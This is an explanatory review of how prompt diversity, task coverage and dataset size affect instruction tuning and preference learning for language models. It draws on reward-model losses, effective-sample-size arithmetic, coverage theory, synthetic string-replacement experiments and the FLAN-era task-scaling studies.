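# Prompt diversity and task coverage versus dataset size in preference and instruction data

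## What counts as diversity, coverage and size

After pretraining alone, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on prompts paired with good answers and on prompts whose competing answers a person or another model has ranked. Prompt diversity is how much the prompts in such a dataset differ from one another. Task coverage is how much of the range of tasks people bring to the model appears in the data, and dataset size is the number of training items. Researchers have spent several years studying whether the breadth of the data or its size better predicts how well a model handles requests that were not in its training data.

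A team that can pay for 40,000 labels, where a label is one rating of one answer, can collect two answers to each of 20,000 prompts or forty answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build models that score answers, fewer than twenty annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 ranked pairs a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, 20,000 pairs would cost $2,000 to $14,000 and take seven to ten weeks, so time may be a bigger constraint than money. Studies differ on which option works better. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gain from extra prompts, whereas *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) reports a larger gain from extra answers to the same prompts. How far the two results conflict depends partly on what each study counted and how it tested the outcome.

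### From data to a trained model

A prompt is the input a model receives, such as a question, an instruction or the conversation so far. A task is a kind of work that many prompts can ask for, such as summarizing or translating. An example is one training item, a prompt with either one answer or a ranked pair of answers.

Instruction data consists of prompts with answers to imitate, and training on it is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). As in pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and is adjusted toward the token that actually came next. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers usually mask the prompt, so only the answer's tokens count toward the error. Prompts therefore affect SFT indirectly, by determining which answers the model practises and what those answers respond to. Lambert recalls that soon after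 the release of ChatGPT, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were the state of the art. He now suggests around a million prompts, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

Preference data gives two or more answers to the same prompt and ranks them. Its smallest unit is the preference pair: two answers, one marked as better. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. For a prompt x with preferred answer A and rejected answer B, training minimizes

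loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The σ term is the probability that the reward model gives to the ranking in the data. Equal scores mean a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If A leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if B leads by two points, the loss is 2.13. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Every comparison also stays inside one prompt. Nothing in the data ranks an answer to one prompt against an answer to another, and for a kind of prompt that is absent altogether the reward model has only resemblance to fall back on.

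Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly under the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It keeps the loss above but replaces each score r(x, A) with β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ). Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that sets how closely training holds the model to that copy. This widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to the starting model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from an open training project at the Allen Institute for AI, uses a variant that divides each log term by the answer's length, because both people and models tend to prefer long answers. Current pipelines often add reinforcement learning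 on problems whose answers a program can check.

A reward model needs its own test, such as best-of-N evaluation, in which an assistant writes N answers to a test prompt, the reward model scores them, and the experimenters grade only the top-scoring one. Hou and colleagues ran this test on 500 mathematics problems, with N set to 4 and to 64. A reward model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would do no better with 64 answers than with one. The test somewhat overstates how much a reward model will help in training. When Hou and colleagues used their reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, the assistant improved much less than the best-of-N results had suggested.

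### Four quantities under one name

"A larger and more diverse dataset" can mean one with more examples, more distinct prompts, more tasks or domains, or a more even spread of examples across those tasks. In an invented example with two datasets of equal size, the narrow one has forty responses per prompt, grouped into twenty separate pairs.

| | Broad dataset | Narrow dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (preference pairs) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
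| Distinct prompts | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks | 10 | 4 |
| Share of the largest task | 10% | 85% |

Even the first row depends on how pairs are counted. Forty ranked answers make 780 possible pairs (40 × 39 / 2), so a team that keeps every pair can report 780,000 examples from the same 1,000 prompts and the same 40,000 labels. That count makes the narrow dataset 39 times as large as the broad one. But pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues noted in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), so the extra 760,000 pairs add much less than the same number of independent pairs would.

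The size of a published dataset also depends on what one counts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a preference dataset, as 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 distinct prompts, with four annotations per comparison, or nearly 42,000 in total. The *ResponseRank* experiments use fewer annotations because they discard ties, which make up about a quarter of the total.

Evenness gets the least attention of the four, and real data is often very uneven. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Contractors sorted the customers' prompts into ten uses. Open-ended generation made up 45.6%, summarization 4.2% and extracting information from text 1.9%. If those shares held for the whole set, about 600 prompts were for extraction. The Tülu 3 team started with a far more lopsided pool.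 It had 23.3 million candidate prompts, but 94% came from a single collection of mathematics problems, so its size was a poor guide to its breadth. The team kept 50,000 prompts from that collection, about 5% of its final SFT mix.

Sources differ on how large each task's share of the prompts should be. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a scheme of about 6,600 tags and a sampling algorithm that balances prompts by diversity and complexity before annotators see them. Lambert instead advises using prompts that resemble the distribution of tasks the model will face, which is rarely uniform. A rare task can count toward task coverage but have too few examples to teach the model much. The number of tasks also depends on how finely a classification divides them. InstructGPT's ten uses and Qwen's 6,600 tags may describe similar ranges of requests, so the ratio between the two counts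 is not a reliable measure of relative breadth.

Much of the literature doesn't define these terms. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data, and "diversity" referred to everything from verbs and weather to annotators' personalities. The reviewers also found curators equating scale with diversity, assuming that a larger collection must be more varied. Their sample ends in September 2022, before most of the datasets that now train assistants, but *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) still finds that it is often unclear which definition a paper uses.

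### Embeddings and clusters

Distinct prompts are easy to count, but judging how different they are requires a measure of similarity, and most diversity metrics, selection methods and audits use embeddings for this. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, so that similar texts lie close together. For example, "Summarize this email" and "Give me the gist of this message" should be close together even though they share few words. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) takes its embeddings from the model that will be fine-tuned, using the last layer at the last token of each example. Other papers use a ready-made embedding model.

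K-means clustering then sorts the points into groups. The researcher picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres, typically at random positions. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each example now has a cluster number, so a dataset can be described by a list of the share of examples in each cluster, such as 12% in cluster 1 and 3% in cluster 2. Pandia and colleagues compute these shares for a full pool and for a subset of it, and use the distance between the two lists to measure how much coverage the subset has lost.

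The result depends on k. At k = 2 almost any subset looks representative, and when k approaches the number of examples in the subset, hardly any does. Pandia and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation over ten random seeds and over values of k that double from 2 up to roughly the size of the subset. A harder problem is that clusters need not match tasks. A request to translate a medical leaflet may land beside a request to summarize one because both concern medicine. The comparison also measures the subset only against the pool, so a subset can score perfectly while missing everything the pool lacks. Papers use "coverage" both for how well a subset represents its pool and for how well it represents what users ask for.

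*From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses clusters alongside two finer measures of diversity, one based on tags that a language model attaches to each text (about four per text) and one based on the variety of individual tokens. A dataset can cover many topics with a repetitive vocabulary, or the reverse.

Embeddings also help to find near-duplicates, examples that differ from another only in wording or small details, but they are less reliable for this. When Lambert and colleagues searched for training prompts that overlapped with their test sets, they had trouble using embeddings to distinguish paraphrases from prompts that were merely similar. They searched instead for shared runs of eight tokens, which caught mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers.

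### Why size and diversity are hard to separate

If a team adds 10,000 prompts from a new source and the model improves, the cause could be more examples, more kinds of prompt, or possibly better answers. Adding new prompts nearly always increases both size and diversity, so a curve of performance rising with the number of prompts cannot show which of the two caused the improvement. Isolating the effect of diversity requires comparing datasets with the same total number of examples or labels.

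Hou and colleagues built a matched-budget comparison from 11,000 mathematics questions. Five solutions to every question make 55,000 training items, and so do forty solutions to one eighth of the questions. Each solution is labeled right or wrong, so an item is a single labeled solution rather than a pair. Li and colleagues drew datasets of exactly 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 prompts. They typically drew seven at each size, ranging from the least to the most diverse selection that a given method allowed. They had one model rewrite all the answers to keep quality roughly level. Larger datasets still generally did better when diversity was controlled, though some small, varied datasets beat larger, more uniform ones.

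A dataset can also grow while its prompts stay the same. Lambert and colleagues took 64,000 prompts with four answers each and formed more pairs from those answers, reaching 383,000 pairs without adding any prompts. Any change in the resulting model must therefore come from the extra pairs.

Datasets with matched budgets can still differ in ways other than diversity. *LIMA* (2023) compares training on varied questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, with training on the same quantity of more uniform how-to prompts from wikiHow, and acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways. Equal numbers of labels can also take unequal effort to produce. Where a program can check the answers, adding a fortieth solution to an old problem takes almost no effort, while adding a new problem takes more. A comparison at equal labels therefore favours new prompts more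 than one at equal effort would.

Some kinds of study avoid the confound better than others. Theoretical work and artificial tasks separate diversity from size most cleanly, because the researcher generates the data and can set the number of tasks exactly, but the findings may not carry over to natural language. Experiments that vary the tasks or prompts in real data usually test the model on tasks excluded from training. They measure generalization directly, but they isolate the effect of diversity only if the total amount of data stays fixed. Studies that split a fixed labelling budget between prompts and responses isolate that trade-off, but only for one labelling method and one kind of test.

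Correlations between a diversity metric and later performance can show that the metric, computed before training, helps predict performance, but not that raising it would improve performance. Pandia and colleagues leave the question of cause open for their own strong correlations. Subset selection studies compare rules for choosing equal-sized subsets from a single pool, so no rule can select what the pool lacks. Audits count duplicates and repeated topics without training a model, so they provide no direct evidence about performance. Ablations, in which an open project removes or adds a data source and trains again, are the closest to real practice but also the most confounded. For example, when the Tülu 3 team left out WildChat, a collection of real conversations, they also made the dataset 100,000 examples smaller.

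A coverage gap is a kind of prompt or situation that people bring to the model but that the data lacks or nearly lacks. Observed failures can show that a gap mattered in a particular case, but they are a poor guide to how often gaps matter, because some gaps cause no trouble and people rarely write those up. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarize code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either.

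## Why a new prompt can teach more than a repeat

Labels on the same prompt provide overlapping information, as with the correlated pairs that Ouyang and colleagues noted. If annotators prefer the shorter of two answers to a question about tax deadlines, they will probably prefer a short answer in the next pair for that question too. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview five members of one household instead of five strangers. Survey statisticians correct for this overlap, and their correction provides the simplest argument for spending a labelling budget on new prompts.

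### Counting clustered labels

Suppose a team has k prompts with m labels each, or n = km labels in all, and wants to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer the shorter answer. Each label is the overall average, plus a part shared by every label on that prompt, plus a part of its own. Let σ² be the total variance of a label and ρ the share of that variance that comes from the prompt. Averaging the m labels on one prompt shrinks the individual part but leaves the shared part as it was. The average for one prompt therefore has variance

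ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Averaging over k independent prompts divides this by k and gives σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n. If the labels were all independent, an average of n_eff of them would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Take 40,000 labels and an illustrative ρ of 0.3. With 40 labels on each of 1,000 prompts, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, which leaves about 3,150 effective labels. With two labels on each of 20,000 prompts, it is 1.3, which leaves about 30,800. The gap depends heavily on ρ:

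| ρ | 1,000 prompts × 40 labels | 20,000 prompts × 2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 13,600 | 38,100 |
| 0.3 | 3,150 | 30,800 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

n_eff cannot exceed k/ρ, no matter how many labels the team adds per prompt. For 1,000 prompts at ρ = 0.3, that limit is 3,333. Another 40,000 labels on the same prompts would raise n_eff by only about 90.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from those users will send, that each has the same number of labels, and that ρ is the same throughout. Near-duplicate prompts are not independent. If the 20,000 prompts are 1,000 questions in twenty wordings each, then each question is a cluster and the effective size can fall back to about 3,150.

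A more serious problem is that a reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, rather than estimating an average. A high ρ may therefore be harmless if it comes from some questions being easier than others. The relevant correlation is between comparisons, meaning how far the reason for preferring one answer in a pair also decides the next pair on that prompt. The narrow dataset has twenty separate pairs per prompt and the broad one has one. If the correlation between comparisons is 0.3, the datasets are worth 2,985 and 20,000 independent pairs, so the advantage of the broad dataset drops from nearly tenfold to just under sevenfold. Experiments that split real labelling budgets are a better guide to the size of this advantage than either figure.

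The formula also gives every new prompt the same value. A team with 20,000 cooking questions could estimate very precisely what people like in answers about cooking and still not know what they want from a code review.

### When a new prompt is redundant too

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, offer an argument that does distinguish between new prompts. They divide all possible answers into blocks, such that the grading criterion treats every answer in a block alike. Right-or-wrong grading makes two blocks, and a five-point scale makes five. The information that a training signal S carries about an answer Y to a prompt Q then splits into two terms:

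I(Y; S | Q) = I([Y]; S | Q) + I(Y; S | [Y], Q)

Here [Y] is the block that contains the answer. The first term is information about which block the answer is in, and the second is information about which member of the block it is. A right-or-wrong grade contributes only to the first term. A reference answer to imitate also identifies one member of the block. This takes ten bits if 1,024 answers are equally good, but those ten bits have no effect on the grade.

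If a grade depends only on the prompt and the block, grading the same answer to the same prompt again adds no information. A new prompt that leads into a block the data has not covered can add as much information as the model's whole uncertainty about the block, which is one bit when two blocks are equally likely. A new prompt in a covered block adds little, even if its wording is new. Li, Sun and Deng use this to explain how earlier work could align a model with only 1,000 varied examples. On their account, alignment has few blocks, roughly helping, harming and refusing, so a small dataset can cover them all.

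A repeat adds no information only if the prompt and answer are both the same and the grade is noiseless. A new answer to an old prompt may fall in a different block, and a second opinion on an old answer adds information if annotators make mistakes. Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time and the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The first label then gives 0.28 bits, and a second, independent label gives another 0.18. Grading was also noisy in Li, Sun and Deng's work. They had a judge model score 1,000 answers sixteen times each against a list of requirements, and all sixteen runs agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the answers.

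Blocks are also hard to define. If the only blocks are "right" and "wrong", a handful of graded answers to a single prompt may cover both, and the argument would then imply that no further prompt is needed. The conclusion about diversity follows only if blocks stand for kinds of situation that a model cannot infer from one another, and the paper gives no procedure for identifying those. The one bit is also a maximum, and a new prompt may provide far less. Li, Sun and Deng describe their framework as "primarily qualitative", which seems right.

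Some of their examples show narrow data having broad effects. JudgeRLVR, a judge model trained only on mathematics with right-or-wrong labels, did better on code, logic and general reasoning than judges trained with domain-specific rewards. In another case, training a model to keep its reasoning short on mathematics also shortened its reasoning on code and general questions. How many kinds of prompt a dataset needs therefore depends on what developers want to teach. One domain may be enough to teach a habit that is right everywhere. If a preference reverses between domains, as when brevity suits a text message but not a contract, the dataset needs examples from both.

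### Coverage in preference-learning theory

Preference-learning theory has a stricter definition of coverage, which Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use to compare DPO with RLHF. Let π_ref be the model that wrote the answers people ranked, and π any model that training might produce. The data has global coverage if, for every such π, every prompt x and every answer y,

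π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for some finite constant C. In words, no model that training could reach may favour an answer more than C times as strongly as the model that supplied the data. If π_ref gives some answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, and training could produce a model that always gives that answer, C must be at least 10,000.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs this condition. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and π_ref produces only the first two. A model can match the true preferences on those two almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third, which never appears in the data. Its performance can then be arbitrarily bad, because the performance measure includes a penalty for drifting from π_ref. When the condition does hold, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of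 the learned scores on the training distribution. If √ε is 0.01 and C is 10,000, the bound is around 100, which guarantees nothing when scores run from 0 to 10.

RLHF needs a weaker condition. It samples answers from the model during training and directly penalizes drift from π_ref, so the inequality only has to hold for models within a limited distance of π_ref. The constant for this smaller set is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

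These results concern answers. Song and colleagues draw prompts from the same distribution for training and evaluation, so their theorems don't cover kinds of prompt that are missing from the data. If anything, the results favour collecting more varied answers to each prompt. But the same mathematical step also applies to prompts. If a kind of prompt makes up 10% of use and 0.1% of the training data, the ratio of the two shares is 100. If no other kind of prompt has a higher ratio, the average squared error in use can be up to 100 times the error on the training distribution. If a kind of prompt that occurs in use is absent from the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

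Models can generalize to answers missing from their training data, though this isn't guaranteed. Song and colleagues ran a small simulation with 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numbers, and a true reward that was a weighted sum of those numbers. They trained on 10,000 preference pairs drawn from the first 50 answers. Both DPO and an RLHF-style method still raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among the 50, because the labelled answers contained enough information to recover the weights. The team then treated 500 answers as unrelated items and labelled pairs from only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen answers, even though it had no information about whether they were good. These results suggest that a dataset needs to cover the features that determine quality rather than every possible answer, although nobody can list those features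 for natural language.

A more recent theory leaves the choice between prompts and pairs open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a prompt as a random set of admissible answers from one common pool, where each answer is admissible with probability p. With M comparisons in the training data, and σ now standing for the spread of the true rewards, they prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

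σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. The number of prompts does not appear. The closest thing to it is p, which stands for how much the admissible answers of different prompts overlap, and so for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. Because p and M enter only as a product, a tenfold drop in overlap lowers the bound exactly as much as losing nine tenths of the data. Aouad and colleagues say that p is not central to their analysis.

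Their experiments don't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts either. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, so the number of prompts also rose, from 2 to 1,000. The peak reward followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model) far more closely than M itself (0.571), but these steeply diminishing returns could come from either the comparisons or the prompts.

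### Reward models that ignore the prompt

A reward model may make little use of the prompts in its dataset, even when they are varied. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that a given pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can reduce its loss using the answers alone. They tested an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets with the prompts replaced by randomly chosen ones. The gaps between the model's scores for paired answers stayed centred on their original values.

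Suppose the data contains "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra" preferred to "Sydney". A reward model that ignores prompts ranks this pair correctly. But it also ranks "Canberra" first for "What is the largest city in Australia?", where the correct answer is "Sydney".

Mao and colleagues split each score into a prompt-free part, which doesn't depend on the prompt, and a prompt-related part. They find the prompt-free part with a criterion based on mutual information, because averaging an answer's score over many prompts can mislead. If one answer scores ten points above another on one prompt and one point below it on nine others, it has the higher average even though the model usually scores it lower. They then prioritize training examples by the size of the gap between the two answers' prompt-free parts. They report that the resulting reward models generalize better than strong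 baselines.

More prompts do not remove this shortcut if each comes with its own pair of answers. To remove it, the data would need some answers that are right for one prompt and wrong for another. Li, Sun and Deng describe a similar failure. They trained a judge to tell correct from incorrect solutions in mathematics, code and logic, but all the correct examples came from Gemini, which wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from a terser model, MiMo. The judge learned to recognize length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stalled, until they rebalanced the sources. Adding problems from the same two sources without rebalancing them would only have reinforced the shortcut.

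### String-replacement experiments

Zhang, Wang and Charton tested the value of new instructions with an artificial task that let them control every property of the data. They reported it in three successive papers from 2024: *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *Only-IF*. Each prompt contains a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model must apply the rule to the first place where it fits. For example, the rule aa → bac turns caaba into cbacba by replacing "aa" with "bac". The team chose such rules because chains of them can carry out any computation, although the experiments use one rule at a time.

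In one experiment, researchers trained small six-layer versions of GPT-2 from scratch, each on one million examples. They varied the number of distinct rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules the models had never seen. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized, even though they saw more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. Accuracy jumped at around 400 rules.

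In a variant of the task, between 10% and 50% of the training inputs did not contain the pattern, and the correct response to those was to copy the input unchanged. Models trained on few rules copied every input, while those trained on about 400 or more also made the replacements. At that point, the share of training inputs without the pattern hardly mattered. The models that copied everything would have scored well on a test set made up mostly of inputs without the pattern.

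Real datasets give some tasks far more examples than others, so Zhang and colleagues also distributed the million examples unevenly. This did almost no harm with 10,000 or more rules, but with 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply as the distribution became more uneven. Their explanation is that rules making up less than 0.1% of the data have little effect on the model, which leaves too few rules for it to learn from. This seems to conflict with their other results, because 0.1% of the data is 1,000 examples, and models trained on 10,000 rules generalized with an average of 100 examples per rule. More likely, the rarest rules in the uneven sets had far fewer than 100 examples each, but the papers do not establish how many a rule needs.

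The rules had to be varied as well as numerous. Zhang and colleagues restricted the rules to narrow families: repeated letters such as aaabbbccc, repeated patterns such as abcabc, and mirrored patterns such as abccbaabc. More repetition makes a family narrower. Models trained on one highly repetitive family could apply new rules from that family but scored zero on less repetitive rules. Mixing repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help, but models trained on a mixture of all three families reached high accuracy with 5,000 rules. They still failed with 500 or fewer. The mixture worked even though none of the training rules resembled the unrestricted rules in the test.

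Varying the strings in the prompts mattered as well as varying the rules, and one did not replace the other. In one experiment, every training string contained the pattern exactly once, while the test strings contained it between 1 and 20 times. With 1,000 rules, accuracy was 0.41. When the training strings contained the pattern 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times, accuracy rose to 0.94 with the same number of rules. The same change raised accuracy from 0.00 to 0.62 with 500 rules, but with 200 rules accuracy was zero in both cases.

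### From strings to algebra, code and general instructions

Most pretrained models can already replace strings accurately, so Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a given number of places. Every training set had 40,000 examples, but the number of distinct instructions varied. With few distinct instructions, the model succeeded only when the right response was to copy the sentence unchanged. With many, it learned the full operation. In the first version of the work, the team also halved a training set of 9,000 instructions. Removing examples evenly did no harm, but removing the same number unevenly impaired generalization.

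*Only-IF* also tested a pretrained Mistral-7B on algebra. Each prompt gives an abstract rule, such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and a long expression. The model must find the part of the expression that fits the rule, such as (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)², and rewrite it. Every training set had 50,000 examples, so training on more rules meant seeing fewer applications of each, but accuracy on unseen rules still rose. A second experiment trained the model to specialize in a few rules and tested it on deeper expressions that used the same rules. Adding some examples of other rules to the training data improved accuracy, but adding too many reduced it.

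Programming showed the same rise and fall. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 20,000 examples and measured the share of problems it solved on the first attempt, averaged over four versions of two programming tests. With only programming examples, the score was 64.2%. Replacing 1,000 of them with general instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of varied everyday requests, raised it to 66.2%, and replacing 2,000 raised it to 67.1%. When 5,000 were replaced, the score fell to 64.5%. For a second model, CodeQwen-7B, 2,000 general examples raised the score from 65.4% to 68.1%, and splitting those 2,000 between Alpaca and a set of reasoning problems raised it to 68.5%. When 3,000 were replaced, adding the reasoning problems lowered the score slightly.

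These gains are modest. DeepSeek-Coder's largest improvement on HumanEval, one of the two tests, was from 62.2% to 68.3%, or ten more of the test's 164 problems. The paper gives a single score for each mixture, without error bars. Zhang and colleagues also report that the best mixture of 20,000 examples beat 75,000 programming examples, which scored 66.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because they updated all of the model's weights in the larger runs but, according to the earlier paper, trained only a small set of added weights in the others. Within the larger runs, replacing 2,500 programming examples with a mixture of Alpaca and reasoning problems raised the score to 68.4%, while replacing 15,000 with the same mixture lowered it to 65.9%.

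For general instructions, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of math, programming and logic problems, and then added either more UltraInteract data or OpenOrca, a broader instruction dataset.

| Training data | All tests | Instruction following | All tests except instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract + 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
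| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract + 20,000 OpenOrca | 45.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The mixed set of 20,000 examples has a higher overall average than the narrow set of 80,000, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quantity. Most of the difference comes from the instruction-following test, where quadrupling the UltraInteract data did not improve the score but adding OpenOrca raised it greatly. On the remaining tests, going from 20,000 to 80,000 UltraInteract examples gained more than four points, and at 80,000 the narrow set was slightly ahead of the mixed one. A simpler explanation is that OpenOrca filled a coverage gap. UltraInteract has few prompts like those in the instruction-following test, so adding more of it could not help there, but it did help on the tests that UltraInteract already covered.

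### Thresholds and pretrained models

The figures of 300 and 1,000 rules come from a small GPT-2 that began with random weights, so a developer should not treat them as targets for a real dataset. The million training examples had to teach that model to find a pattern, copy letters, and treat the rule in the prompt as an instruction. With few rules, it could reduce its training error by memorizing them, and it had no earlier training to favor a more general solution. A pretrained model already has most of the general solution. Its threshold for plain string replacement may be close to zero, which is why Zhang and colleagues had to add the cipher.

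The threshold varied even for GPT-2. When the examples were evenly spread, 1,000 rules were enough, but when they were very uneven, 1,000 were too few. With 500 rules, accuracy on varied test strings ranged from 0.00 to 0.62, depending on the training strings. Replacement rules are separate and countable, while the number of tasks depends on how they are classified, so there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. The first paper lists the lack of real instruction data and of a theoretical justification among its limitations. The later papers use real data but don't report a threshold for it.

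The direction of the effect has held up better. With the total number of examples fixed, replacing some repeated instructions with new ones helped GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B on artificial tasks. It also helped both programming models until the new examples displaced too much of the programming data. Those pretrained models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model probably knows more of the common tasks before fine-tuning, so the same new instructions may help it less. Adding variety also has diminishing returns, since GPT-2 gained little from more rules once it could handle unseen ones.

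The narrow-family result should transfer too, because it concerns the data more than the model. Thousands of differently worded prompts can still let a model rely on one shortcut, such as a pattern of repeated letters or a style of answer that always wins. A new prompt teaches a pretrained model less if the model would already have handled it correctly, so a developer can learn more by testing the model on a new kind of request before buying data for it than by counting prompts.

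## Experiments that change the number of tasks or prompts

Researchers varied the number of tasks in natural language data before anyone varied the number of replacement rules. Between 2021 and 2023, several teams turned existing datasets for translation, question answering and similar tasks into instruction data. They then fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of these tasks and tested them on held-out ones. Their models were far weaker than today's, so the scores are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain. The designs are still worth knowing because they tested generalization to whole kinds of task that were missing from training.

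### From seven clusters to 1,836 tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) grouped 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion parameters on this data to produce FLAN. In one experiment, they held out the clusters for commonsense reasoning, question answering from memory, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and trained on between one and seven other clusters. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven.

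Training always ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, so adding a cluster reduced training on the existing ones instead of lengthening the run. This comes close to a matched budget, although the number of distinct examples still grew. The weakness is that Wei and colleagues tested only one order, adding the clusters with the most datasets first. Sentiment analysis might have looked more useful if it had been added earlier.

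*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used far more tasks, with 88 contributors assembling 1,616 of them across 76 types. Each task came with a written definition and examples. The English experiments used 757 tasks for training and 119 tasks of other types for testing. The team trained T5, an open Google model, in a version with three billion parameters, on random subsets of the 757 tasks. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the number of training tasks added roughly the same number of points.

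Adding more examples of the same tasks helped much less. Performance stopped improving at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 examples across all 757 tasks. The tasks average 3,106 examples each, so using the full collection would have required around 2.4 million examples, about fifty times as many, for little or no benefit. Since extra examples of old tasks had stopped helping, the gains from adding tasks probably came from the new tasks themselves and not from the larger number of examples.

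Wang and colleagues also compared the effect of adding tasks with the effect of using a larger model. The three-billion-parameter T5 model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks, and a T5 model about a quarter that size scored almost the same, 48.0, after training on all 757. For comparison, an untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2, and one trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3. Most reference answers in the collection are short, so these results provide little evidence about essays or long conversations.

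In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and then on the full collection. The collection combined the FLAN datasets, *Super-NaturalInstructions* and several other sources. Chung and colleagues had used it in 2022 to train Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Longpre's team measured held-in performance on eight tasks included in every subset, and held-out performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

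Performance on the held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, but MMLU performance kept rising log-linearly up to the full 1,836 tasks for every model except the smallest.

### Why practised tasks and new tasks respond differently

Dilution probably causes the decline on held-in tasks. If every task had an equal share of the training, the eight held-in tasks would make up 100% of a subset of eight, 4% of a subset of 200 and 0.4% of the full collection. At first, related tasks compensate for the reduced training, because one question-answering dataset helps with another. Most later additions are too different to help, but they still take up training time and some of the model's capacity. This fits Longpre and colleagues' observation that larger models, which have more spare capacity, peaked later and lost less.

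A held-out task has no training examples, so adding other tasks takes nothing away from it. Each new task makes it more likely that something in the training data resembles the held-out task. New tasks also make it harder for a model to do well while ignoring the instructions. A model trained on eight tasks can often recognize the task from the input alone. With 1,800 tasks, the same news article might require a summary, a headline or a topic label, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

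FLAN performed substantially worse on held-out task clusters when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same tasks without instructions, or with only the dataset name in their place.

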